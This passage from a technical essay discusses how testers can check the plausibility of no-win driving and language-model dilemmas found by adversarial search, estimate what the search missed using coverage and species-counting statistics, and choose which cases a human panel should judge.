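An optimiser keeps whatever raises its score, so it will find absurd situations if they score well. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes searches in which other vehicles ram the tested car from the side or change lanes right in front of it. The searches rewarded any attack on the tested car, and ramming is the easiest kind.

A search for no-win situations has even more reason to drift this way. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in and keeps its speed, and the car behind brakes at once. A formula from Yang and colleagues, simplified, gives the smallest gap at which braking still prevents a collision:

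d = (v_car − v_other)² / 2b

where b is the braking rate. For a car at 108 km/h, a vehicle at 72 km/h and braking of 8 m/s², d is about 6 m. The optimiser therefore doesn't need an unusual combination of road, weather and traffic. It can put the other vehicle 5 m ahead, with something on either side, and collect its reward.

Yang and colleagues instead reward the other vehicle for staying slightly further away, where a car that reacts promptly can still avoid it. This reward would remove many real no-win situations along with the absurd ones. A search for dilemmas has to remove only the absurd ones, so testers need to check the plausibility of each situation it finds, meaning how likely the situation is under the conditions in which the system will operate.

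### Likelihood in ordinary traffic

The cheapest check compares a scenario with recorded driving. Adaptive stress testing does this during the search, by penalising improbable disturbances, but testers can also do it afterwards. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) used 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a fixed route. The recordings contained 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead braking, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. The researchers described each case with two or three numbers, such as speed and gap, then placed a small bell curve over every recorded case and averaged the curves:

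f(x) = (1 / Nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here N is the number of recorded cases, xᵢ holds the numbers for case i, d is how many numbers each case has, K is the bell curve and h is its width. f is high where many recorded cases lie close together. The researchers call a scenario reasonably foreseeable if it falls within a range that real traffic goes outside less often than a chosen rate, such as once in 100 hours of driving.

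This works well for common situations, but no-win situations lie in the tails of the bell curve, where there are few or no recorded cases and the result depends mostly on the curve's shape. A second method, from the statistics of extreme values, fits a curve to only the most extreme 10% of cases. By the first method, a vehicle ahead brakes at an average of more than 5.4 m/s² roughly once in 100 hours. By the second, this happens about once in 4,800 hours. The two estimates from the same recordings differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

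More data would settle whether a found situation could really happen, but De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that this takes roughly as many hours of recordings as are expected to pass between occurrences of the event. For an event that happens once per billion kilometres, that is 20 million hours at an average of 50 km/h. The recordings must also match the conditions in which the system will be used, and theirs came from daytime driving in good weather.

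Models that score each movement separately can also miss manoeuvres that are improbable as a whole. SaFeR's attacking vehicle chooses only among the most probable moves, and Cui and colleagues conclude that this keeps its driving natural. But if it makes six moves in a row that, according to the model, only one driver in twenty would make, the probability of the whole manoeuvre is one in 64 million, even though no single move looks strange. Testers should calculate the probability of the complete manoeuvre as well.

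A model of ordinary traffic also lacks information about causes missing from its recordings. It would give Goodall's bus on the bridge a probability close to zero, although bus drivers occasionally faint at the wheel.

### Crash reports and near misses

Crash reports cover some situations that ordinary driving data leaves out. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models that handle both text and images to turn US crash reports into simulations. One agent interprets the investigator's sketch, another builds the road, and a third assembles the events from 42 ready-made elements. A genetic algorithm then chooses speeds, distances and timings so that only the intended vehicles collide.

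On 50 reports, 92% of the reconstructions ended in a crash, compared with 8% when a model wrote the simulation directly. The reconstructions had the right number of road users in 98% of cases and the right relative starting positions in more than 60%. In a separate test of road layouts alone, lane counts were correct about half the time.

A matching crash report is good evidence that a kind of crash happens, but much weaker evidence that the people involved had no good option. Whether they had a way out depends on the speeds and distances, which the algorithm chose to produce a collision. Testers should build many versions that fit the same report and count how many are no-win. If only one in fifty is, the report gives little support to the situation that was found. *CrashAgent* can also add vehicles that the report never mentions. If a dilemma exists only because of such a vehicle, the report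 is no evidence for it.

Recordings of near misses supply some of the missing detail. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo explain that crash databases include severe crashes but often lack their causes, because investigators arrive afterwards and may never learn that a driver was distracted. Cameras inside ordinary cars record such causes, though they seldom capture a serious crash.

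Testers could also use their scheme for sorting crashes and near misses to find dilemmas. It has categories for a driver who swerves to avoid one danger and comes into conflict with somebody else. They also mention a car that brakes suddenly for a child and is hit by a tailgating driver. In cases like these, somebody on a real road exchanged one risk for another, possibly without having time to notice. Each conflict in the scheme involves at most two road users, so testers would have to look for chains of conflicts to find cases that endanger a third.

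### A second simulator or a test track

A situation that depends on a quirk of one simulator should not recur in another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in pairs of simulators. On average, only 47% of the failures they found by searching in a single simulator recurred in another. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%.

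Two simulators can make the same mistake. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and warns that agreement between simulators doesn't establish that they agree with physical tests. It distinguishes false alarms, where a system fails only in simulation, from false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality.

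*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares two driving systems on a small model car. One steers directly from camera images, and the other detects obstacles using a depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| System and course | Simulation | Real model car |
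|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, same course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers inserted simulated objects into the real car's sensor data, the number of failures matched the real car's in all three rows. The depth-sensor system had failed because of what it perceived, since it completed every run, in simulation and in reality, once it received the true positions of the obstacles.

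For no-win situations, errors in how the simulated car moves may matter more, because the inner search has to establish what the car could physically do. The model car's left turns had a 45% smaller radius in simulation than in reality. With a fault like that, the search would find escapes that the real vehicle couldn't make, and so miss true no-win situations. The exact figure won't apply to full-size cars.

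*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests that repeated simulated scenes with a full-size automated car on a Californian test track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy hesitated in the road. Five of the eight track runs of scenes that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision. When the simulated scene had been safe, 93% of track runs were safe. With only eight runs of unsafe scenes, the true share that would also be unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

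These studies measured whether a particular system fails again, which is easier to check than whether every possible manoeuvre would fail. A track test can disprove a no-win situation with one successful escape past dummies and inflatable cars, but it can't prove that no escape exists. Because track time is expensive, it is probably best used to try the two or three escapes that came closest to working in simulation.

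### What an attentive driver could have prevented

A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses a simulated skilled and attentive human driver to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions. According to UN News (2026), newer UN rules similarly require automated cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. They also require virtual testing tools to meet strict criteria for credibility.

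De Gelder and Op den Camp quantify the 2021 standard. Their simulated driver reacts after a random delay averaging 0.92 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². They ran 10,000 simulations of each type of scenario. Few ended in a collision, so they ran more simulations of the dangerous cases and corrected the result for this selection.

| Scenario type | Collisions in 10,000 runs | Corrected estimate per scenario |
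|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 9 | 0.078% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 24 | 0.21% |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 0 | 0.0003% |

These estimates must be far too high. The recordings contained about 21 braking scenarios and 5 cut-ins per hour, so at these rates an attentive driver would crash about once every 39 hours. The bell curves may put too many extreme cases in the tails, or real drivers may anticipate trouble and steer around it, which the simulated driver can't do. The researchers present the figures as a proof of concept and say the realism of the simulations still needs checking.

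They also classify individual scenarios by repeating each one with new random reaction times until they are 99% sure whether the driver crashes more than half the time. This takes at least seven runs, because seven identical results would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the true crash rate were 50%. If the driver does crash more than half the time, the collision counts as not reasonably preventable. For example, if the vehicle ahead loses 85% of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², a collision is preventable when both vehicles start at 72 km/h but not at 108 km/h.

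A cut-off of 0.5 is too low for identifying no-win situations. A driver who crashes in 60% of runs escapes in the other 40%, so anyone who reacted quickly had a way out. Testers should use this check only to reject situations where the simulated driver regularly escapes without endangering anyone else, since the car had a good option in those. The check can't confirm that a situation is no-win, because a car that reacts faster might have a good option even when the simulated driver always crashes.

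The regulation's duty to avoid collisions covers only those that are both foreseeable and preventable. A dilemma can be foreseeable but not preventable, so a manufacturer could meet this requirement without considering whom its car endangers when a collision is unavoidable.

### Review by people who know the setting

People can easily spot some errors that software misses. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which generates photorealistic dangerous scenes, combined automatic quality checks with visual inspection. The software had found a feasible path for the threatening vehicle in 979 of 1,060 attempts, but only 73% of the scenes selected for review (188 scenes) passed the checks and inspection.

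Looking at the images mostly catches faulty ones, but judging whether a situation could really happen takes knowledge of the setting. A bus driver could explain whether a bus that has drifted halfway across a bridge can still steer back. A hospital pharmacist would know whether a question about overdoses sounds like one a nurse would ask.

Reviewers are less reliable at judging how often something happens, because a vivid scene can seem more likely than it is. Testers should ask reviewers whether the details fit together, and should estimate the frequency separately themselves. They could also mix the found situations with reconstructions of real crashes, without telling reviewers which are real. If reviewers can reliably pick out the found situations, their reasons will show what the search gets wrong.

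A language model can do some of this checking. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* lists a generator, AnchorDrive, in which a language model drives and a language model also decides whether to accept the scene. This takes little effort, but the driving and the checking may suffer from the same mistakes about traffic.

### Comparing generated requests with real conversations

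For language models, testers can compare a generated request with what users really send. Software can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then find the real conversations closest to the request for a person to read. A close match is strong evidence that the situation could happen, because somebody has already asked nearly the same thing.

Finding no match is only weak evidence that a situation won't happen. If nothing in a million conversations, about the size of the WildChat collection, resembles the request, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day might then receive the request up to 300 times daily. AI companies have far larger samples in their own logs, so they can run this check better, as far as their users' privacy allows.

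The match should include the details that create the conflict. An invented user tends to state every relevant fact in one paragraph, but a real user may leave out the fact that makes the request a dilemma. The model then has to decide whether to ask about it.

### How often a fleet would meet the case

Suppose testers estimate that a scene occurs once per billion kilometres, and the fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year. The expected number of occurrences is

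100 million / 1 billion = 0.1 per year

or about one in ten years. An error of a factor of 100 in either direction changes the answer completely.

| True frequency | Expected occurrences in the fleet |
|---|---|
| Once per 10 million km | 10 a year |
| Once per billion km | 1 in 10 years |
| Once per 100 billion km | 1 in 1,000 years |

A panel should discuss a situation before deployment if it is expected to occur ten times a year across the fleet, because the first case would probably arise within weeks. If it is expected only once in a thousand years, the panel's time is better used on other work, unless the fleet is about to grow enormously.

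Errors of this size are easy to make. The two statistical methods above differed by a factor of nearly fifty, even for a far more common event. Multiplying separate estimates is no more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a heavy vehicle drifts into the car's lane at close range once per 10 million kilometres, that one in ten of these cases happens where the car can't leave the road, and that one in ten of those leaves too little time to brake. The product is once per billion kilometres. If all three estimates are five times too low, the true frequency is 125 times higher.

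The frequency also depends on how broadly testers define the case. A bus with exactly those dimensions, speed and angle will never appear again, but a large vehicle blocking the lane where there is no room to leave the road is far more common and raises much the same moral question. Testers should therefore group scenes by who is endangered under each action still available, and estimate the frequency of each group.

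### How strict the filters should be

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) considers balancing danger and plausibility the central challenge in generating such scenarios. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) warns that strict demands for realism may make an adversarial search less effective. In a search for dilemmas, strict filters remove the rare cases the search was meant to find. For example, at 50 km/h, a limit of at least once in 100 hours means at least once in 5,000 kilometres, so an event that occurs once per billion kilometres is 200,000 times too rare to pass. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a large deployment may need a much lower limit, but a lower limit also requires more data.

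Requiring a situation to pass every check increases the chance of rejecting one that could really happen. If each of five checks wrongly rejects 20% of the real cases, and their errors are unrelated, only about a third of the real cases pass all five. Testers should reject a situation outright only if it is physically impossible or somebody has confirmed a way out. Otherwise they should keep it and record the result of each check, along with a range for how often the situation might occur. A well-documented crash of the same kind should outweigh a low score from a traffic model, because the model learned from recordings in which nobody crashed.

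## Estimating what the search has missed

Plausibility checks apply only to the situations that a search has returned, so testers also need to estimate how many it missed. They do this with coverage, the share of relevant situations, by a stated measure, that the search has reached. A coverage claim needs a defined space of situations, a measure of how much each part of that space counts, and a stopping rule. SEED-SET's doubling of the number of target cases is a result about speed rather than coverage, because nobody knows how many such cases exist. Testers should fix the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping when the results look good will probably overstate coverage.

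In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) adopt the view that coverage should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. This rules out measuring coverage by kilometres driven, which have no upper limit, or by failures found, whose total is unknown. A percentage makes progress easy to report, but requiring that 100% be achievable favours search spaces small enough to cover completely.

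### Grids and combinations

The simplest method divides each variable into levels and tests every combination. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) uses three distances on the map around the car's target, with six levels each, which gives 216 combinations. The researchers call the levels arbitrary and say they chose these distances mostly for being easy to understand and program.

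One test per cell is enough only if every situation in the cell has the same result, which isn't true at the edge of the feasible region. For example, a cell might cover speeds of 40 to 50 km/h and pedestrians 10 to 15 m ahead. By the earlier arithmetic, a car at 40 km/h stops just short of a pedestrian 10 m away, while a car at 50 km/h hits them, so a single test could give either result. Smaller cells would help, but the number needed grows quickly. Ten variables with six levels each make 60 million cells, which would take 19 years to simulate at ten seconds per run.

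Testers can save time by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. For those ten variables, fewer than 100 well-chosen runs cover every pair. But the bus scenario on the bridge requires at least three conditions at once: a vehicle in the car's lane, no safe way off the road, and too little distance to brake. Testing all pairs doesn't guarantee that any run combines all three.

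In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose covering pairs of conflicting actions. In their example, an ambulance approaches an automated car from behind, and making way could mean damaging another vehicle or hitting a road user. A full set of tests would include every such pair. This suits a search for dilemmas better than a grid of speeds and distances, because it counts the choices people would have to judge. It would still miss actions nobody listed, and one scene per pair can't show how the choice changes when the likely damage goes from a scratch to a serious crash.

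### Scenario categories

Another approach sorts recorded traffic into categories and checks whether the tests include each one. De Gelder and colleagues applied ten categories, such as cutting in and overtaking, to drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. About 75% of the recorded moments fell into at least one category. Adding an eleventh, for moments when the vehicle being studied has no vehicle ahead of it, would raise this to 100%.

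That category fills the gap without describing anything dangerous. The researchers point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also cover everything. Their recordings contain 2,992 cut-ins, but full coverage of cut-ins wouldn't show whether any of them left a driver without a good option. Coverage fell sharply when the researchers checked whether the categories included vehicles behind the car, which matter in many dilemmas about braking.

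In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) ask how much data it takes to find every category of traffic scene. They trained a neural network to sort three-second motorway scenes into categories, then added an imaginary category that makes up one scene in 1,000. They drew scenes at random by computer until every category had appeared, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows how many scenes were enough in 95% of the repetitions, along with results from an earlier study that used artificial data.

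| Data | Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 15 | 2,991 |
| Artificial | 45 | 3,001 |
| Motorway recordings | 64 | 3,853 |
| Motorway recordings | 128 | 29,986 |
| Motorway recordings | 253 | 35,773 |

The network's training set had 9,841 scenes, so the same data would count as complete with 64 categories and badly incomplete with 128. The jump probably comes from categories with only one or two scenes. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also balanced the data so that changing lane to the left, changing to the right and staying in lane were about equally common, which means "one in 1,000" doesn't refer to ordinary motorway traffic.

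The categories also depend on the network's input. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that coverage based on grouping similar scenarios is only as good as the features used to compare them. Here the features were the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. If two scenes differed only in whether the next vehicle was a full minibus or an empty one, the network would receive the same input for both, although people might judge them differently.

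### Every combination at a junction

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* comes closest to a proof of full coverage. At a simple three-way junction, a vehicle can make six manoeuvres, so two vehicles can combine them in 36 ways, and their paths overlap in 24. A program checks every combination and keeps those in which every other vehicle's path overlaps the tested car's, so it can't miss any of them.

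The researchers did this for two junctions with up to four vehicles. After removing duplicates, they had 2,094 combinations but simulated only 373 (18%). They dropped the rest because two vehicles would have started in the same place, which happens when both make the same manoeuvre at the same speed. The method could include these cases if the vehicles had different speeds.

Each simulated combination also stands for an unlimited number of real scenes. The vehicles followed the middle of their lanes at fixed speeds in default weather, and never left the road or made two manoeuvres in a row. At least one factor outside the list of combinations affected the results. At a junction whose four arms have the same shape, left turns ended in a collision in 39.4% of runs from the safest direction and 94.8% from the most dangerous. The researchers attribute the difference to the buildings and trees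 around the junction.

The rule about overlapping paths can remove the vehicle that makes a scene a dilemma. If a vehicle's path doesn't overlap the tested car's, the researchers treat the scene as equivalent to one without that vehicle. This makes sense if the car stays on its path, but a car that swerves to avoid one vehicle may hit another whose path it wouldn't otherwise have crossed.

### Distance between requests

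For language models, testers can measure how different two requests are by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Zhang and colleagues selected requests one at a time, always taking the one furthest from those already chosen, and stopped when the next was within 0.4 of one they had already chosen. They selected about 300,000 of their roughly 410,000 requests this way.

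The threshold is generous. In one of the researchers' example pairs at 0.4, two parents are each considering a start-up job that takes 70 to 80 hours a week, and both worry about missing their children's early years. They ask nearly the same moral question. Distances can also be too small when one detail matters a lot. Adding "I can't see a way forward" to the nurse's question about overdoses might barely move the embedding, but it should change the answer.

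Even a perfect measure of the distance between requests would show only how varied the 300,000 requests are, not what share of real uses they cover. To estimate coverage, testers could take a random sample of real conversations and count how many have a similar generated request. Full coverage of real conversations would still leave out uses that don't exist yet. The search is also limited by its starting list of values, which came from conversations with one company's models.

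### What a random sample can show

Random sampling gives a firmer answer, at least about frequency. Suppose testers simulate n drives, chosen at random from the traffic the car will meet, and find no dilemma. If a share p of all drives contains one, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

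because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 drives without a dilemma, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A fleet that makes a million drives a year could still meet up to 300 dilemmas. To show that they occur less than once per billion kilometres, testers would need three billion kilometres without one. The bound also assumes that testers recognise every dilemma they meet. If their method overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

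If the sample does contain no-win situations, testers can estimate how many future ones will be of a type they haven't seen. The Good–Turing estimate, from work on counting species, is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 500 randomly sampled no-win cases include 18 types that appear once, U is 18/500, or 3.6%.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 500 cases at random. The probability that its type doesn't appear among the other 499 is 18 in 500, because 18 of the cases are the only ones of their type. The next case the car meets is compared with 500 cases instead of 499, so the probability that its type is new is nearly the same.

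Many types can be missing from a sample even if they account for a small share of future cases. Suppose the 500 cases contain 60 types, of which 18 appear once and 9 appear twice. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen types as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types that appear once and twice. Here that is 18²/(2 × 9), or about 18 missing types. The sample would then cover about 96% of future cases but only about 77% of the types. The second figure matters more for a panel that wants to discuss each kind of dilemma once.

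Both results depend on how finely testers divide the types. If every exact speed and angle counts as a new type, each of the 500 cases is the only one of its type and the estimate is 100%. The estimate falls to zero if "somebody gets hurt" is the only type. A reasonable compromise is to group cases by who is endangered under each available action, as suggested earlier for estimating frequency.

One example may also not be enough to test a type properly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to estimate how much of a system's use will fall into conditions that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in the tests.

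Collecting 500 no-win cases at random is the hard part. If one drive in 10,000 contains a no-win case, finding 500 takes about five million drives. This is easier for language-model testers, because a company can sample from millions of real conversations.

### Why search results don't fit these formulas

Both formulas assume that the cases are drawn at random from real use. An adversarial search chooses each case based on what it has already found. If it runs 10,000 simulations without finding a dilemma, 3/n doesn't apply, since nearly all of them may have been variations of one scene.

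Good–Turing can fail even more badly, because a search that keeps finding the same types of failure leaves few types that appear only once. The stress test of two cars at a crosswalk returned 25 failures, all of one type. Good–Turing would have given an estimate of zero for unseen types, but a modified search of the same scene found two more types.

Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds altered inputs to other software to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the software's code as a species. In one example, after a fuzzer had tested an image-processing library for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

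The estimate of how many paths existed was less reliable. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 formula put coverage at 77.6%, which implies a total of about 6,400. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, which would put coverage at 12 hours at about 91%. Across six programs, the estimates became more accurate as testing continued. But *STADS* also notes that they cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer also runs far more tests than a driving search. After a day, this fuzzer needed about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes, to find its next path. At ten seconds each, 1.3 million driving simulations would take 150 days on one computer.

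Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analyse the underlying problem, which they call adaptive bias, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. As the fuzzer learns, its probability of finding a particular error rises. An estimate based on its whole history includes the early period, when it was worse at finding errors, so the estimate can be too low. The paper introduces estimators to correct for this, but they estimate what the fuzzer would find next, whereas a car company needs to know what its cars will meet on the road.

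Importance weighting can sometimes connect the two. Testers deliberately oversample dangerous scenes, then give each scene x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) is the probability that the search would choose it. The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the no-win scenes, divided by the number of scenes sampled. Suppose half of 1,000 samples are close cut-ins, which occur on one real drive in 10,000.

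| Kind of drive | Share of real drives | Share of samples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| All others | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 |

If 100 of the close cut-ins are no-win and none of the other drives are, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000 drives. Finding as many cases by ordinary random sampling would have taken about five million drives.

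The method gives a good estimate for the danger testers already suspected, but the other half of the sample provides very little information about other dangers. If just one of the 500 drives in that half had been no-win, its weight of 2 would have raised the estimate a hundredfold, to about one in 500. Finding none shows only that the rate among ordinary drives is below 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate.

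It also requires both probabilities. A program that samples from a known distribution can supply q(x), but a genetic algorithm usually can't, because each scene depends on a long chain of earlier results. If the search can never produce a scene, q(x) is zero and no weight can correct for its absence. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists already use a similar correction when they search more thoroughly where they have found rare animals, but software testers still have to develop their own. The real-traffic probability p(x) is also uncertain. As Ding and colleagues explain, more simulations reduce the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty in the traffic model.

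### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a model came to behaving badly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate, for each request, the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows a particular bad behaviour. This probability might be 1 in 10,000 for a request that the model almost always refuses. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

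Only one request in n has a chance of a bad answer above Q(n). Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance, so −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third. If this continues, one request in 10,000 will have at least a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample.

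They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. By the 3/n rule, 900 requests with no bad answers would show only that 90,000 requests would probably produce fewer than about 300. The forecast is more informative because it assumes that the trend continues.

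Testers could adapt this to no-win situations. For a language model, they could sample many answers to each real request and record the share that judges reject. For a car, they could record the lowest risk that any manoeuvre achieves in each random scene. They could then use the trend in the worst cases to estimate how often cases in a larger sample would cross the threshold. A high rejection rate would not prove that every possible answer is bad, so people would have to examine those cases separately.

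The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the sample, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the requests differ. Requests can change as users find new purposes for a model and attackers replace methods that fail. The researchers also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while a popular model handles billions. Even so, forecasting looks like the best available way to estimate the frequency of situations too rare to appear in a random sample. An adversarial search can find behaviour too rare to matter, and it can miss common problems if it explores the wrong kind of input.

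### Gaps that a percentage hides

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, doubt that coverage measures mean much for today's automated cars. The measures assume that if a car completes a manoeuvre from one state, it would also complete it from every state along the way. Testers often also assume that a car that passes a hard test would pass easier versions of it. Most of the eight open-source driving systems the researchers tested broke these assumptions. The researchers also argue that many tests put cars in situations they could not possibly handle, then wrongly count the result as a software failure.

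The first criticism is serious for searches for software failures, but less so for searches for no-win situations. Whether a car could physically escape doesn't depend on how consistently its software drives. If no manoeuvre avoids an obstacle 10 m ahead, normally none will avoid it at 9 m either. Testers can therefore draw conclusions about neighbouring scenes more safely, provided their inner search is good. The impossible tests are the ones they are trying to find.

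Other gaps affect both kinds of search. If the simulator contains no cyclists, ice or roadworks, neither will find a dilemma that involves them. Some harms also go unmeasured. In the ambulance example from Akintunde and colleagues, a car that does not make way may avoid every collision while the patient's condition gets worse. A search that counts only collisions would rate staying put as a good option.

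Engineers can also easily forget that patient when they list the people at risk. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that different groups run the tests separately, each with its own description of what matters, and then compare the results. They particularly want to help people with little influence over how such systems are designed. Comparing results could reveal harms that engineers would miss, but only for groups that someone thinks to invite.

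A result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. An update that makes a car follow more closely can lead it into situations the old version never encountered, and a language model that gains access to email can cause harm it previously could only describe. Strictly speaking, the count of drives without a dilemma restarts at zero after each update. Testers can save some work by replaying the dilemmas they have already found, but this shows only whether those dilemmas remain.

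Zhang and colleagues noticed that each model they used to write requests favoured certain topics, so they divided the work among three. Comparing what different models find can give a rough idea of how many types of no-win situation are missing. If one model finds 40 types, another finds 30, and 20 are the same, then the second found half of the first one's types. If it also found half of all types, there are about 60 in total, of which the two together have found 50. This works only if the models search independently. Two models trained on similar text will probably miss the same types, which makes the estimate too low.

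### What testers can honestly claim

A defensible statement about a car might read:

> We simulated 10,000 drives, chosen at random from our model of daytime traffic in this city, with version 4.2 of the software. In every drive, at least one of the 50 manoeuvres we tried kept each person's risk of death below 1%. If the traffic model is accurate, we are 95% confident that no-win situations, in which none of the 50 would do so, arise on fewer than 3 in 10,000 drives. A separate adversarial search of 80,000 simulations found 12 types of no-win situation. We do not know how many types it missed.

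The statement separates the random sample from the adversarial search because only the random sample supports a claim about frequency. It gives the number of manoeuvres and the threshold, so readers can see what counted as no-win. Testers could add that they had decided to stop the search after, say, 10,000 simulations without a new type. This is a sensible way to limit how long the search runs, but it isn't evidence that no undiscovered types remain.

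They could also state a percentage for a defined list, such as every pair of manoeuvres at a particular junction, if they say what the list leaves out. They would have no basis for claiming to have found 95% of all dilemmas, because nobody can list them all.

Deployment provides a better test of the search than any of these estimates. Testers can check each no-win situation that a car or model encounters in real use against the types on their list. If 10 of the first 20 match nothing on the list, the search covered only about half of the cases that occur, whatever its estimated coverage was. To make this comparison, companies would have to record near misses as well as crashes, and they could make it only after some of the harm that the search was supposed to anticipate had happened.

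## Choosing which situations people should judge

A search may return thousands of no-win situations, but a panel that spends half an hour on each can judge only 60 in five six-hour days. Whoever picks those 60 decides which moral questions the panel discusses. Testers can rank cases by how much harm they involve, how much they differ from one another, how much people's answers would reveal, or how strongly people are likely to disagree.

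### Harm and variety

The obvious rule is to multiply how often a case occurs by how severe it is. This directs people's time to the cases that hurt the most people, and it is easy to explain to a regulator. But some severe cases leave nothing to decide. A better version multiplies frequency by the amount of risk that the decision changes. For two actions a and b, this amount is

M = Σ |R_i(a) − R_i(b)|

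where R_i is the risk of death to person i. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car, swerving right instead of braking lowers the pedestrian's risk from 4% to 1% and raises the passenger's from 0% to 2%, so M is 0.05. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Times a year | Deaths each time | Frequency × severity | M | Frequency × M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
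| Truck hits a stationary car | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Bus on the bridge | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The truck ranks first by severity but last by M, because the stationary car has no real choice. The order of the other two is unreliable, since frequency estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 50.

Either ranking may fill the list with near-copies of the top case. To get variety, testers can take a typical case from each of the earlier groups, which were based on who is endangered under each action. Choosing the cases that differ most from each other would favour unusual ones. It would also remove pairs of nearly identical cases, which philosophers such as Keeling use to find out what matters. A few such pairs are worth keeping, because if people would brake for one pedestrian but swerve for two, the pair shows that the number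 of pedestrians affects their judgment, which neither case shows alone.

### Expected information

Bayesian experimental design is a way of choosing the next test by how much it should reduce uncertainty. Testers assign probabilities to competing hypotheses, in this case about what somebody values, and update them after each answer. The expected information from a question x is

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer to x)]

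where θ is the unknown set of values and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is one bit.

Suppose a person is equally likely to put pedestrians first or to minimise total deaths. Asking them about a case where both priorities lead to braking gives no information about which one they hold. Asking about a case where the priorities lead to different actions gives one bit if the person's answers always match their values, but only 0.39 bits if they match 85% of the time.

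*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on simulated people. Each simulated person compared up to 50 pairs of cases, much as someone might decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Two methods, one Bayesian and one simpler, picked informative questions, and a third picked questions at random.

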